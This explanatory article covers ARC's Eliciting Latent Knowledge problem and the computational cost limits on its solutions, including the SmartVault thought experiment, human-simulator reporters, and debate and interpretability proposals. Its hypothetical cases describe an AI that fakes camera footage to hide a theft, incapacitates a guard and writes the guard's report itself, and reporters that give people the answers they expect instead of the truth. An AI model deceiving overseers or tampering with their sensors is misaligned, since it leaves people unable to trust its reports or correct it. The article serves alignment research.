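# Computational cost limits on solutions to eliciting latent knowledge

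## How a prediction model can know something its trainers cannot see

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows when its trainers cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment (making AI systems do what their builders intend), posed the problem in December 2021. The knowledge is "latent" because it is part of the system's internal computation but does not appear in its output.

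ARC wants a solution that takes little more computation than training and running the same AI without the honest answers. Researchers have also tried penalising large or slow answering components during training, hoping that the honest one is smaller or faster than the others. Both ideas are easiest to follow through the example ARC built the problem around.

### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. An AI operates the actuators, because no human knows how to combine them against a clever thief. The AI's central component is a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted footage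 and rate it, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

Some of these sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by how the result looks on camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the problem to lay readers with an example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and takes the real one. The predicted footage shows a diamond on a pedestal, so it rates as well as footage from a plan that stops the thief, and the ratings give no basis for choosing the plan that works. If stopping thieves is hard and faking pictures is easy, the search may well select a plan that results in a faked picture.

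More cameras would help for a while, but ARC doubts that they would help against a system able to carry out very sophisticated plans. ARC also dislikes the idea of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Even a guard who walks in and writes a report is only another sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

The predictor "knows" about the photograph in the sense that information about it is somewhere in the predictor's computation, and the task is to extract that information. The predictor correctly forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the thief had taken the real one. A model without information about the photograph would have predicted an empty pedestal.

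ARC proposes attaching a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in plain language. People could then ask it whether the diamond would still be in the room under each plan. If the answer is "no", they could reject the plan even if they never work out how the diamond would be stolen.

Training a reporter requires questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for the plans that matter. ARC's baseline is to collect answers from easier cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and tampers so clumsily that observers notice. People label what happened and train the reporter on those labels, hoping it will keep answering truthfully once a stronger AI is in charge.

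### Two reporters that learn the same lessons

Whether that hope is sound depends on what goes on inside the predictor, so ARC picked a definite stand-in for it: a Bayes net. This is a graph whose nodes are variables ("what is the voltage on this wire?", "is the diamond in the room?") and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Each node carries probabilities for its own values, given the values of the nodes that point to it (its parents). Multiplying these together gives a probability for every complete state of the world:

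P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probable values of the rest. It is easy to draw a random world from the net by starting at the top and sampling downwards, but inference can be very hard because it requires finding the best explanation of the observations.

The predictor fixes the first video segment and the action sequence, infers a joint distribution over all its other nodes, and uses this to predict the second video segment. The human labeller has a different Bayes net. The labeller sees both video segments and the actions, infers everything else, and answers from the nodes relevant to the question.

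ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which sets each node in the human's net by applying some function to the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's node to match. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what such functions are, or even why they should exist. They work with cases like this one, where the right translation is obvious. ARC's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, names this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

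ARC fears a reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the first stretch of video, the actions, and the predicted second stretch from the predictor. It then runs inference in the human's net to get the answer that the labeller would reach. It does not use anything else in the predictor, including whatever represents the photograph.

Asked "Is the diamond in the room?", the two reporters answer as follows.

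| What happens | What a person concludes from the footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked picture | It is there | No | Yes |

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's 2022 account of a contest for solutions, compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where its theft has been hidden. The footage is identical in both worlds, so a reporter that works from what a human would see has to give the same answer in each.

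The training set contains only cases that people understand, like those in the first two rows, and in these cases the two reporters agree on every question. They therefore have the same training loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. Gradient descent adjusts a model step by step to lower this loss, so the data favours neither reporter. Which one training produces depends on other biases in the procedure, such as a bias towards whatever is simpler to represent.

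That outcome assumes perfect labels. Suppose the set has 10,000 questions and a well-made fake fooled the labellers on five of them. The direct translator answers those five truthfully and is marked wrong, while the human simulator repeats the labellers' mistakes and gets a perfect score. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a single wrong label, after which "say what the questioner thinks is true" still fits all the examples but "tell the truth" does not. This only applies to mistakes a model can learn to predict, such as believing a convincing picture. If a labeller simply pressed the wrong key, nothing in the footage would predict the error, and the human simulator would get that question wrong too.

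Christiano and colleagues nonetheless set labelling errors aside. They think there are many ways to reduce them, such as counting an answer as wrong only when people are confident that it is, or training a second AI to point out how a label might be mistaken. A method that reliably produced the direct translator from perfect labels would also probably still work with a few bad ones. If it needed only 10,000 examples, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They note that others, including the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, put more weight on bad data. But even with perfect labels, the direct translator only ties with the human simulator, which seems a good reason to work on that problem first.

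The same problem arises outside the diamond example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system. It gives the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are equally good policies until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under several grades of oversight, still uses ARC's two reporters to describe the problem.

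### One plausible failure is enough

Nothing so far shows that a real training run would produce the human simulator, and ARC does not claim that it would. ARC holds proposals to a worst-case standard, rejecting a training method if it fails in even one coherent scenario, however unlikely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano applies this standard to computational cost as well as honesty. He rejects a proposal if any plausible story ends with an AI that is "either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive".

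The work proceeds as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter the method ought to find in that world, and the breaker names a bad reporter that the method could find instead. The builder may argue that the breaker's world makes no sense. If that fails, the builder needs a new method.

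The human simulator is a counterexample to the baseline above. In the next strategy, the builder has a trusted person operate the controls, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers happen to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker responds with a better simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human's net and so checks all hundred weaknesses. This simulator matches the operator's labels throughout training but fails later, when the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that no human's model of the world includes.

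Neural networks are not Bayes nets, and Christiano and colleagues agree that a real model would be a mess of heuristics and special cases. They defend the Bayes net as a possible way to reason about at least parts of the world, and argue that it would be odd for a method to handle a messy model but fail on a tidy one. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that the Bayes net is one test case among several, and that ARC's training methods do not rely on it.

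The breaker also can't use just any story. Christiano once attacked a proposal with a story in which the AI simulates the world atom by atom, then noticed that the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. He replaced it with a story in which the AI's model is merely lower-level or more alien than the human one.

ARC has two main reasons for such a strict rule. First, a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. Second, a researcher can reject a dozen ideas on paper in the time it takes to build and test one. The drawback is that a counterexample shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work. ARC says its failure cases "may or may not come up in practice", and a reader who cares mainly about the systems that companies will build can accept every counterexample and still think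 a rejected method is worth using. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a worst-case solution exists. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how ARC's researchers have since turned to estimating a model's behaviour directly from its weights.

### What counts as a clear failure

ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, so it admits only cases where the machine clearly knows something. Otherwise, every round could end in an argument about what the machine really knows, and the game would make no progress.

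The question must be about something concrete that people understand, and the model must understand the question too. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, the answer "yes" is plainly false. But if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the right answer is debatable, and ARC would not count a strange reply against a method.

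The model must also have predicted better because something in its computation tracked whether the diamond was really there. The case of the faked picture meets this test, since the predictor got the footage right only by taking the picture into account. If the predictor had missed the theft, a false "yes" would be an error rather than a failure to report what it knew. Christiano and colleagues say these signs are strong evidence of knowledge but do not define it. That evidence is enough for the case of the hidden theft.

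### A limit on cost and a penalty on cost

Since the two reporters can tie on the data, something other than the data has to choose between them. A natural candidate is a cost penalty, also called a regularizer: a term added to the training loss that rises with the reporter's size, its running time or some other measure of expense. Training then minimises

total loss = question-answering loss + cost penalty

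and when the first term is equal for both reporters, the cheaper one wins. The penalty helps only if the direct translator is the cheaper of the two.

Under the computational limit, the whole system, including the reporter, may use only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark, which is the same AI trained in the ordinary way without an honest reporter. The limit does not determine which reporter results from training.

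A limit on computation and a penalty on computation can have different effects, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the predictor uses 1,000 units of computation per question, the limit allows a reporter 50 more, and the human simulator uses 5. If the direct translator uses 20, both reporters are within the limit, and the penalty selects the simulator. If the translator uses 3, the penalty selects the translator instead, and the limit doesn't affect the choice. If the translator uses 2,000, no penalty can bring it within the limit.

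## The case for a strict cost limit, and the methods it rules out

The figures in that example are invented. ARC has never specified how much extra computation a solution may use, but it has specified which quantities must stay close to those of the unaligned benchmark. These limits matter because several of the most obvious ways to find out what a predictor knows fail mainly because they require too many resources.

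### What a solution may cost

Christiano and colleagues start from a model M, a loss function and a training procedure such as gradient descent. Together these produce the unaligned benchmark. The model can be trained for almost any task, including predicting video, predicting how people would label images, or acting in an environment for a reward. One example benchmark is Cakey, an AI that bakes cakes and gets a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious they are.

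A solution consists of a modified model, M⁺, and a way to train it. M⁺ takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs as M, but afterwards it can also answer a question in ordinary language. It has to meet four conditions:

1. Training M⁺ takes a similar amount of computation to training M.
2. M⁺ runs in similar time to the trained M.
3. When nobody asks a question, M⁺ gets a similar loss to the trained M.
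4. When somebody asks a question Q, M⁺ gives an answer A, and there is no other answer A′ that it unambiguously "knows" to be better.

The condition on answers is the honesty requirement. The conditions on training, running time and loss limit what honesty may cost.

Forcing a predictor to use only human concepts could make it readable, but it may then forecast worse and fail the condition on loss, however honest it is. Changing the reporter is much less risky. Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of compute to train and the reporter takes 10. Doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120. A method that interferes with how the predictor learns could require far more compute than that, or leave the predictor permanently less accurate.

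ARC does not define "similar". Elsewhere in the same document, Christiano and colleagues speak of using only slightly more computation than training the benchmark takes, and they add in a footnote that the extra computation should ideally scale "sublinearly", or more slowly than the benchmark's own. If it grew as the square root of the benchmark's computation, a benchmark that took 10,000 units to train would need 100 more (1%), and one that took 1,000,000 units would need 1,000 more (0.1%). Under linear scaling, an extra 10% would stay at 10% however large the benchmark became. If the extra computation grew faster than the benchmark's, the method would eventually need too much computation to be practical, even if it seemed to need little on small models. Sublinear scaling is only a hope, though, and is not one of the four conditions.

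Computational costs can also be one-off, as with training, or recur with every question, as with running time. The vault's AI considers many plans for each decision, so even a little computing per question adds up. One second for each of 100,000 plans comes to almost 28 hours.

A reporter's description length, the number of bits needed to specify it, is separate from its running time. A reporter could be an enormous lookup table that answers immediately, or a short program that runs for a week. None of the four conditions limits description length directly, but a longer description usually takes more data and computation to learn.

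The conditions do not mention human labour either, but ARC worries about it. Christiano and colleagues consider collecting a billion labelled examples without a single error, and say that taking extreme care over each one might cost too much. At ten seconds each, the labelling would occupy about 1,400 people full time for a year.

The extra compute needed to learn a reporter can also recur. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that works out what objects are in a scene and then trains a small special-purpose model to simulate them quickly. That small model may have latent knowledge too, so the reporter has to solve a miniature version of ELK for each new input. If learning a reporter adds 10% to the compute needed to learn a model, this is not a great burden. If it multiplies the compute by a thousand, that multiple applies again every time the predictor trains a small model.

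### Why the extra cost has to be small

The argument for the limit depends on what other people will do. Everyone could avoid the problem by refusing to build AI that chooses incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results, but Christiano and colleagues worry that this way of choosing plans will be very effective. That would create strong incentives to build such systems, and "despite our best efforts someone may deploy them", even at serious risk.

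A working but expensive honest reporter does not remove those incentives. Suppose two firms sell vaults with the same AI, but one includes an honest reporter and charges ten times as much. The camera footage shows a diamond on a pedestal in both cases, so customers can't see what the extra money buys until it is too late. Some will buy the cheaper vault, and if a bad system endangers people other than its owner, the careful customers suffer too.

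The careful firm's AI may also have to compete with the careless firm's. ARC hopes more broadly for AI that keeps people safe and keeps their options open while they work out what they want in the long run. Christiano and colleagues expect this to go well only if such an AI is as capable as the unaligned systems around it. An AI that uses most of its computation to explain itself has less left for competing with a rival that does not. The conditions therefore cover performance as well as computation.

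According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment tend to expect either that ELK will prove easy in practice or that developers can get by with weaker AI whose work people can check piece by piece, and then have that AI solve the harder problems. A solution that required little compute and worked in the worst case would make both hopes unnecessary. It would help most if AI progress is fast or if governments and companies fail to coordinate.

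All this supports keeping the extra cost low, but how low depends on how much developers and their customers would pay for honesty. The argument for a low limit would be considerably weaker if a rule made every developer pay. In a recent account of its agenda, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the limit more loosely, hoping for aligned systems at a "manageable alignment tax", the tax being the extra cost of making a system aligned. In its newer work, ARC still compares methods with an alternative that needs little computation. It wants its weight-based estimates of a network's behaviour to do at least as well as running the network on random inputs. For multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, it has an algorithm that beats random sampling on average.

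### Automating science

The human simulator, a reporter that imitates people, is dangerous because the predictor knows things that people don't. If people learned everything the predictor knows, the simulated human would know it too, and the reporter would do no harm.

Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, including reading books, considering arguments and running experiments. People alone probably could not keep up with a fast-learning AI, so AI assistants would do most of the science. Those assistants might themselves be misaligned. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for avoiding this, and all three break a task into smaller and smaller pieces until people can judge the smallest ones directly. Nobody has shown that any of them would produce trustworthy assistants, but Christiano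 and colleagues assume that they would, to find out whether a problem remains.

With these assistants, the vault's trusted operator could learn the obscure fact about transistors and use it to fool the observers. The labels would then favour the direct translator in such cases.

The remaining problem is the amount of computation required. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which keeps any adjustment that improves the forecasts, whether or not anyone could explain it. Science, even when machines do it, makes changes that people understand. There is no particular reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent could need less than science for some kinds of knowledge and more for others.

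Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They compare the cost of training a more powerful future version with the cost of training a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would cost much more. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks to predict it, and people might know only that those networks predict well.

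The claim that gradient descent can find some knowledge with far less compute than science is an intuition, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* offers no measurement to support it. The paper says that a builder could defeat it with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. It also gives an example where science might well do better. If an AI thought in terms of vibrating strings while people still used the standard model of particle physics, scientists would be well suited to working out how the new structures produce the old ones. But the paper considers such a neat difference unlikely. Under the worst-case standard, one plausible kind of knowledge that takes gradient descent little compute and science a great deal is enough to rule out a method that relies on science.

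Suppose training the predictor takes 1,000 units of compute, the limit allows 50 more, and complete understanding through science would take 100,000. Using those 50 units on science will teach people something and improve the labels. The bad reporter will improve too, doing the best inference it can in the best human-understandable picture that 50 units can produce. It will still fail when the vault's AI exploits something that picture leaves out.

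The budget therefore becomes part of the definition of the human simulator. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center describes the human's Bayes net as everything people understand at the end of assisted inquiry, and it limits the computation available for training the assistants. It expects that people could eventually grasp the missing facts with enough time or help, so the counterexample depends on the limit. Without the limit, critics would need a different objection to automated science, but the method might still fail because the assistants' honesty was only assumed.

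Anthropic has automated some alignment research with agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that search the literature and propose methods for fixing one alignment failure at a time. An objective benchmark measures whether each fix works. Anthropic contrasts these problems with ones that are hard to supervise, including eliciting latent knowledge, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes go unnoticed. Cheaper research would not necessarily satisfy the cost limit either, because the limit applies to the ratio between the cost of science and the cost of predictors. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, the ratio doesn't change.

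Automated science also provides much more than ARC needs. Christiano and colleagues imagine a case in which an AI knows that viruses cause influenza, but people think bad air causes it. They do not require the AI to explain viruses to these people. Similarly, the owner of a diamond wants to know whether it is still in the room and doesn't need to understand the physics of how it left.

### Giving people what gradient descent finds

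If gradient descent is such a cheap way to learn, perhaps people could borrow its results. Imitative generalization is a speculative proposal for doing so, and it has three parts:

1. Consider all the changes people could make to their Bayes net, from one new fact about transistors to a complete replacement.
2. Train a model to predict what people, with AI help, would forecast if they adopted a given change.
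3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a deduction for changes that people find improbable.

If z stands for a change, the search looks for the z with the highest value of

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(later video | earlier video, actions, z)

Here P(z) is how probable people initially thought the change was, and the sum adds up how well they would predict each video after adopting it. The trained model replaces the people during the search, so nobody has to study millions of candidate changes. People then use the highest-scoring net to operate the vault and label what happened.

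This should fit the budget, because the search can use about as much computation as training the benchmark would have taken. It also deals with the bad reporter from the previous method. The new labels draw on the best net that gradient descent can find, so a reporter that uses only the best net that science can find will get some of them wrong.

This works only if the winning change leaves people's familiar concepts intact. If it adds some facts about transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" alone, people can still answer questions about diamonds. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the best net may lack those variables. This is ontology mismatch, in which the variables that predict best don't correspond to human concepts. People could follow the new net step by step, predict the footage very well, and still have no idea whether the diamond was in the room. It could be worse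 if a variable kept the name "diamond" but came to stand for something else, since people might not notice and would go on labelling with confidence.

Christiano and colleagues describe several forms such a mismatch might take. For example, an AI might predict the course of a society from alien principles about how ideas spread, without reference to what individual people want or believe. They worry most about messy cases that have no neat layers and that people lack the words to describe. In the large language models of 2021, they saw some computations that people could recognise and many that people couldn't. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts, but they were not willing to rely on it.

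An obvious repair is to add a term to the score that rewards keeping the old concepts. But this might reduce accuracy, and if the best readable net forecasts worse than the best unreadable one, the condition on loss rules the repair out. Another hope is that people need gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors, and can fit the results into a picture of the world that they otherwise understand. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because they are interested in the worst case, where broad and incomprehensible models are extremely useful and quick to build. The approach seems reasonable to try in other cases.

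### Studying the trained model

People who have an excellent neural net that they can't interpret could study it. Scientists may not have been able to discover the net within the budget, but now that it exists, people can observe it working.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of our own universe, which they run as a simulation. The aliens also supply enough computing power to run it and a program that turns the results into video, so people can watch themselves walking around and talking. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the universe's rules unaided. With the code running in front of them, people might match its parts to everyday things in "a mere few years", and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it.

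A few years is still far too long. If a company trains a new predictor every six months, the model examined in a four-year study will be eight generations old when the study ends. The newest model may arrange its knowledge differently, so at least some of the work would have to be redone. Most of the study is human work, which the formal conditions leave out, but the argument from competition applies to delay as well as computation. If AI assistants do the studying, their work counts as computation and the conditions apply directly.

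Interpretability research, which examines how neural networks compute their outputs internally, is a modest version of this study. It is quick when the answer is simple. If a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, researchers can find it by looking through the neurons. In the hard cases for ELK, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of what goes on inside the predictor, and that function may even take longer to describe than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues note that when an interpretation is complicated, researchers can easily invent the structure they are looking for. Even after years of work on a model, a team therefore still needs some way to check that the structure it found is really there.

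### Trying every correspondence

A computer could search for the right correspondence instead. As an illustration, suppose a predictor has a million variables, each of which is either on or off, and suppose that whether the diamond is in the room depends on exactly 20 of them. The number of ways to choose 20 variables from a million is

1,000,000! / (20! × 999,980!) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰¹

A machine that tested a billion billion sets of twenty variables every second would need about 10⁶⁶ times the present age of the universe to test them all. Finding the right rule is even harder than choosing the variables. Twenty on-off variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a rule for finding the diamond has to give a "yes" or "no" for each one, so every set of variables has 2¹,⁰⁴⁸,⁵⁷⁶ possible rules. If one variable were enough, the search would be trivial because there would be only a million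 candidates.

These numbers rule out a complete search, but they do not show that the right reporter is hard to find. Gradient descent regularly finds good networks among astronomically many bad ones without checking every candidate.

Enumeration has a second problem. Even with a computer fast enough to test every reporter on the list, someone would still have to choose which one to keep. Labels from cases that people understand aren't enough to make that choice, because the human simulator is also on the list and gets them all right. Nobody yet has a test that the direct translator passes and every bad reporter fails.

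Christiano and colleagues expect such a test to check whether interpretations of different parts of the predictor fit together, and to involve some judgement about which interpretation's concepts are less likely to be made up. If they could define those checks completely, they would have a plausible solution to ELK, since a training procedure could use them as its loss function. The missing test is therefore a more basic obstacle than the length of the list.

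Exhaustive search can also require too much computation for a bad reporter. In a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that a reporter could still answer questions from it but could no longer work out in detail what a human would believe. ARC replied with a compressor that secretly relies on the human simulator. It works out which worlds a human would consider possible and encodes those as briefly as it can. The most naive version has to list every possible world. ARC was unsure whether any version was computationally feasible, although it thought that shortcuts would exist in some settings. Because its objection needed the extra pessimistic assumption that one was feasible, ARC awarded the proposals a prize. So the breaker in ARC's game, like the builder, has to consider how much computation its strategy requires.

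### Simulating vaults with known answers

If trainers knew the truth in cases that fool human observers, they could at least reject any reporter that repeats what observers believe. Christiano and colleagues agree that correct labels for these cases would favour the direct translator. A simulated vault seems to provide such labels, because whoever runs the simulation can look up where the diamond is, whatever the simulated camera shows.

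Simulating the tricks that matter is difficult. If programmers model transistors according to their current understanding, a theft that relies on an unknown fact about transistors can never happen in the simulated vault. To simulate such a theft, they would have to simulate the deeper physics from which that fact follows, throughout a building full of electronics.

A toy world from Christiano and colleagues illustrates how much computation a simulation can take. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, so producing one number they see means tracking a million cells at every step. A real room has vastly more atoms behind each pixel of a photograph. A faithful simulation may also have to include the computer that runs the vault's own AI. The Alignment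 Research Center's contest rules explicitly allow for worlds like the toy one, with short, simple laws whose consequences take an enormous amount of computation to work out.

A very detailed simulation would also contain only atoms, with no variable for "diamond". The programmers know where they put the diamond at the start, but after a complicated plan ends they need a rule for recognising a diamond among the atoms. In the Game of Life example they have one, because each familiar object is a known pattern of cells. For a world whose basic parts are less familiar, finding the rule means solving the translation problem again.

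Simulations that use less compute could still be useful in practice. They would catch reporters that fail on known tricks, and they might encourage reporters to answer honestly in general. But imperfect simulated footage may look different from real footage, and a reporter could learn to give true answers about simulated footage and the answers a human would give about real footage. Training on the simulated labels would not penalise this behaviour.

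### Slow procedures as definitions

A procedure can be worth describing even if it would take far too much work to run. The average height of a country's adults is the result of measuring all of them, but statisticians can estimate it from a few thousand because everyone agrees on what the full measurement would be.

ARC would like something similar for ELK. Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any Bayes net, not just suggest that they probably would if they saw it. They do not expect to have time to carry out the procedure, but they want to be convinced that a team of people, or a large structure of AI debates, could do so with enough time. A precise account might then suggest a loss function that is practical to compute in an ordinary training run.

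*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats human values in much the same way. In one of its proposals, a person chooses whom to trust with a decision, perhaps a slightly older and wiser version of themselves. That person chooses somebody else, and so on through a long chain. What the last person wants defines the AI's goal. Nobody carries out the whole process, and the AI only has to predict enough about it to act sensibly in the meantime. The Alignment Research Center's recent agenda also calls for a mathematically well-defined function that scores an AI's outputs, and accepts "even a slow and impractical one".

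Turning a slow definition into a fast reporter is a separate problem. Suppose a team spends a year on one predictor and establishes the true answers to 1,000 questions that would fool an ordinary observer. The team could train a fast reporter on those answers, but a reporter that simulates a better-informed observer might also match all 1,000.

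## The case for accepting a higher cost

A slow but reliable way to find out what a predictor knows would be valuable if developers were willing to accept the slowdown. In a public discussion of ARC's report, the AI researcher Jared Kaplan asked whether ARC had a strategy that solves ELK and whose only failing is that it sacrifices too much capability. An example would show which strategies escape ARC's counterexamples. It would also give researchers a starting point, since speeding up a slow solution is often easier than finding a fast one from scratch.

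ARC had a solution only for developers willing to accept weaker AI. These developers could train a model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen, and use science and debate to improve those people's predictions. An AI that ran a vault using this model would never choose a plan that relies on a fact about transistors unknown to people, but it also couldn't stop a thief who had discovered that fact.

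Kaplan then explained that the computational cost could be very large, and could grow with the AI's capability, as long as it put no ceiling on that capability. ARC replied that costs and ceilings are hard to tell apart. Debate and similar methods may scale very far, in theory at least to NEXP, a class of problems whose proposed answers can take exponentially long to check. In practice, the ability of the AI assistants limits these methods, and nobody knows where that limit lies. Apart from these methods, ARC considered the problem open at any computational cost. It guessed that finding a solution guaranteed to take at most exponentially more time than the unaligned benchmark would be about as hard as finding one guaranteed to take at most ten times more.

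ARC's main reply to anyone who finds the limit too strict is that a larger allowance might not help much, because most kinds of slowdown can get arbitrarily bad in the worst case. ARC also expected the approaches it found plausible to be roughly competitive anyway. It emphasised the limit partly because automated science seems as if it would work with enough computation, and without the limit ARC would need stranger counterexamples. But the reply depends on a guess about how hard solutions are to find, and a single extremely slow solution would be good evidence against that guess.

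Another reader asked whether ARC considered ELK solved if the cost limit were dropped. ARC guessed that automated science would fail even then, at least without a lot more work, though it described its objections as "a bit of a mess". Training data would still be finite, so the assistants might learn the wrong goals. People might never work out all the science, however long they had. Even if they could, goal-directed processes arising inside the computation might overtake them, and ARC did not know how to prevent that without at least a weak form of competitiveness.

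Kaplan also suggested a concrete way to spend the money. Developers could force parts of a network to communicate only in ordinary language, have people check that the text was relevant, and have weaker AIs paraphrase it to block coded messages. Kaplan expected this to reduce efficiency greatly, perhaps enormously, though possibly less for very capable systems.

ARC thought the result would depend on what the training rewarded. If developers trained each part to follow a process that people considered sound, the system would be safe but limited, much as debate is. ARC wanted to see people try this, and thought it might be enough if developers showed restraint. If training instead adjusted the text until the results were good, people might be able to read every sentence without understanding why the whole system worked. Extra computation therefore makes this approach safe only in the version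 that limits what the AI can do.

### A vault at five times the price

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* argues for debate and iterated amplification (IDA). Its author expected ARC's report to contain a fatal flaw in these methods and found only that they might need a lot of computation. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter has too little computation to keep up with the vault's AI, and the obvious remedy is to give it more. Developers could also drop the unreadable planner and have AIs debate each plan before a human judge.

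The essay adds that diamond owners are not in a race, because nobody is worse off if one owner finds a better way to protect their own diamond. A vault that can't protect a diamond is also not competitive, however little it costs. In a comic scene at a yacht party, a guest tells the others that they are wasting their money on a debate-based vault at five times the price, but later admits that the cheap vault held a photograph up to its own camera and lost the diamond.

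The essay concedes that cost could matter a great deal to real AI companies racing one another, which is the situation ARC's argument from competition addresses. The guests at the party had also heard warnings about the cheap vault, whereas ARC worries about buyers who can't tell the two products apart until it is too late. Debating every plan excludes plans that no judge could follow even with help, so the result is again the weaker AI that ARC offered Kaplan. A bigger budget for the reporter is the better suggestion, but it assumes that some budget would be enough.

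### Asking for less knowledge

The amount of computation needed also depends on what counts as knowledge. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argues that ELK is intractable if the correct translation can be arbitrarily hard to compute. Researchers would then have to show that it can't be that hard, weaken the requirements of ELK, or accept a solution that may take very long to compute. People still call the algorithms for inference in Bayes nets solutions, even though the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

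The hardest of Demski's three levels of difficulty treats the predictor as knowing everything that anyone could infer from its activity. If the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to report how they will fall, even if the predictor never worked that out. This standard errs on the side of safety, because a reporter that knows too much does no harm, but meeting it could require simulating the world in great detail.

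At the middle level, the predictor knows something only if a reasonably short and fast program could extract it. Demski compares a book that explains a very fast sorting algorithm with an encrypted copy of the same book. Both contain the algorithm, but only the owner of the readable copy can use it.

To make this precise, Demski considers programs that read a full record of the predictor's computation and either answer a yes-or-no question or decline to. Any answer a program gives must be correct. If a program is K bits long and runs for T steps, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the answer when the program does not decline and

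K + log₂ T < L

A 200-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 210. If it took a million times as long, it would score only about 230, the same as a program 20 bits longer that ran at the original speed. L-knowledge therefore allows far slower reporters than ARC's condition on running time does.

A low score does not guarantee that the program is easy to find. The definition ignores a program that is right 95% of the time, although such a program could be very useful. Demski also worries that the definition might miss some real knowledge. He conjectures that if an AI's plan importantly depends on a fact, the AI has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that revealed all such knowledge would reveal the hidden facts that the AI's plans importantly depend on. The reporter might still miss a theft that the AI could have noticed but had no reason to act on.

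The easiest level covers only what the predictor knows that it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with chemistry. That person has the chemical knowledge in some sense, but isn't aware of it. Deceiving people requires awareness of the truth, so a reporter that worked only at this level might still prevent deception. Besides being quicker to run, it might be easier to find. However, this level would give a weaker guarantee, and Demski has no formal definition for it.

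Christiano wants the reporter to reveal only what the predictor uses to lower its loss. He hopes the difficulty of translation stays in proportion to the predictor's complexity, so he does not accept that hard translation makes ELK intractable. If someone found an impossible case, he would restate the problem, but he knew of none. Under his definition, much of the extra computation at Demski's hardest level would go toward finding facts that the predictor never used.

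### Science or interpretability

A more pessimistic argument is that much of the computational cost is unavoidable, because any serious attempt at ELK becomes a project to automate either science or interpretability.

The argument treats a reporter as a dictionary between the predictor's internal variables and human words. Training selects for a dictionary that makes the trainers' answers true, and many dictionaries may do so. One could match "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. More data would expose crude mistakes of that kind, but a reporter could also make up a dictionary for each case by predicting what a person would say and then assigning meanings to the predictor's variables that make the statement true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that this sort of thing is possible, since every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation in which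 all of them are true. Such a reporter would translate correctly by its own dictionary and still give the human simulator's answers.

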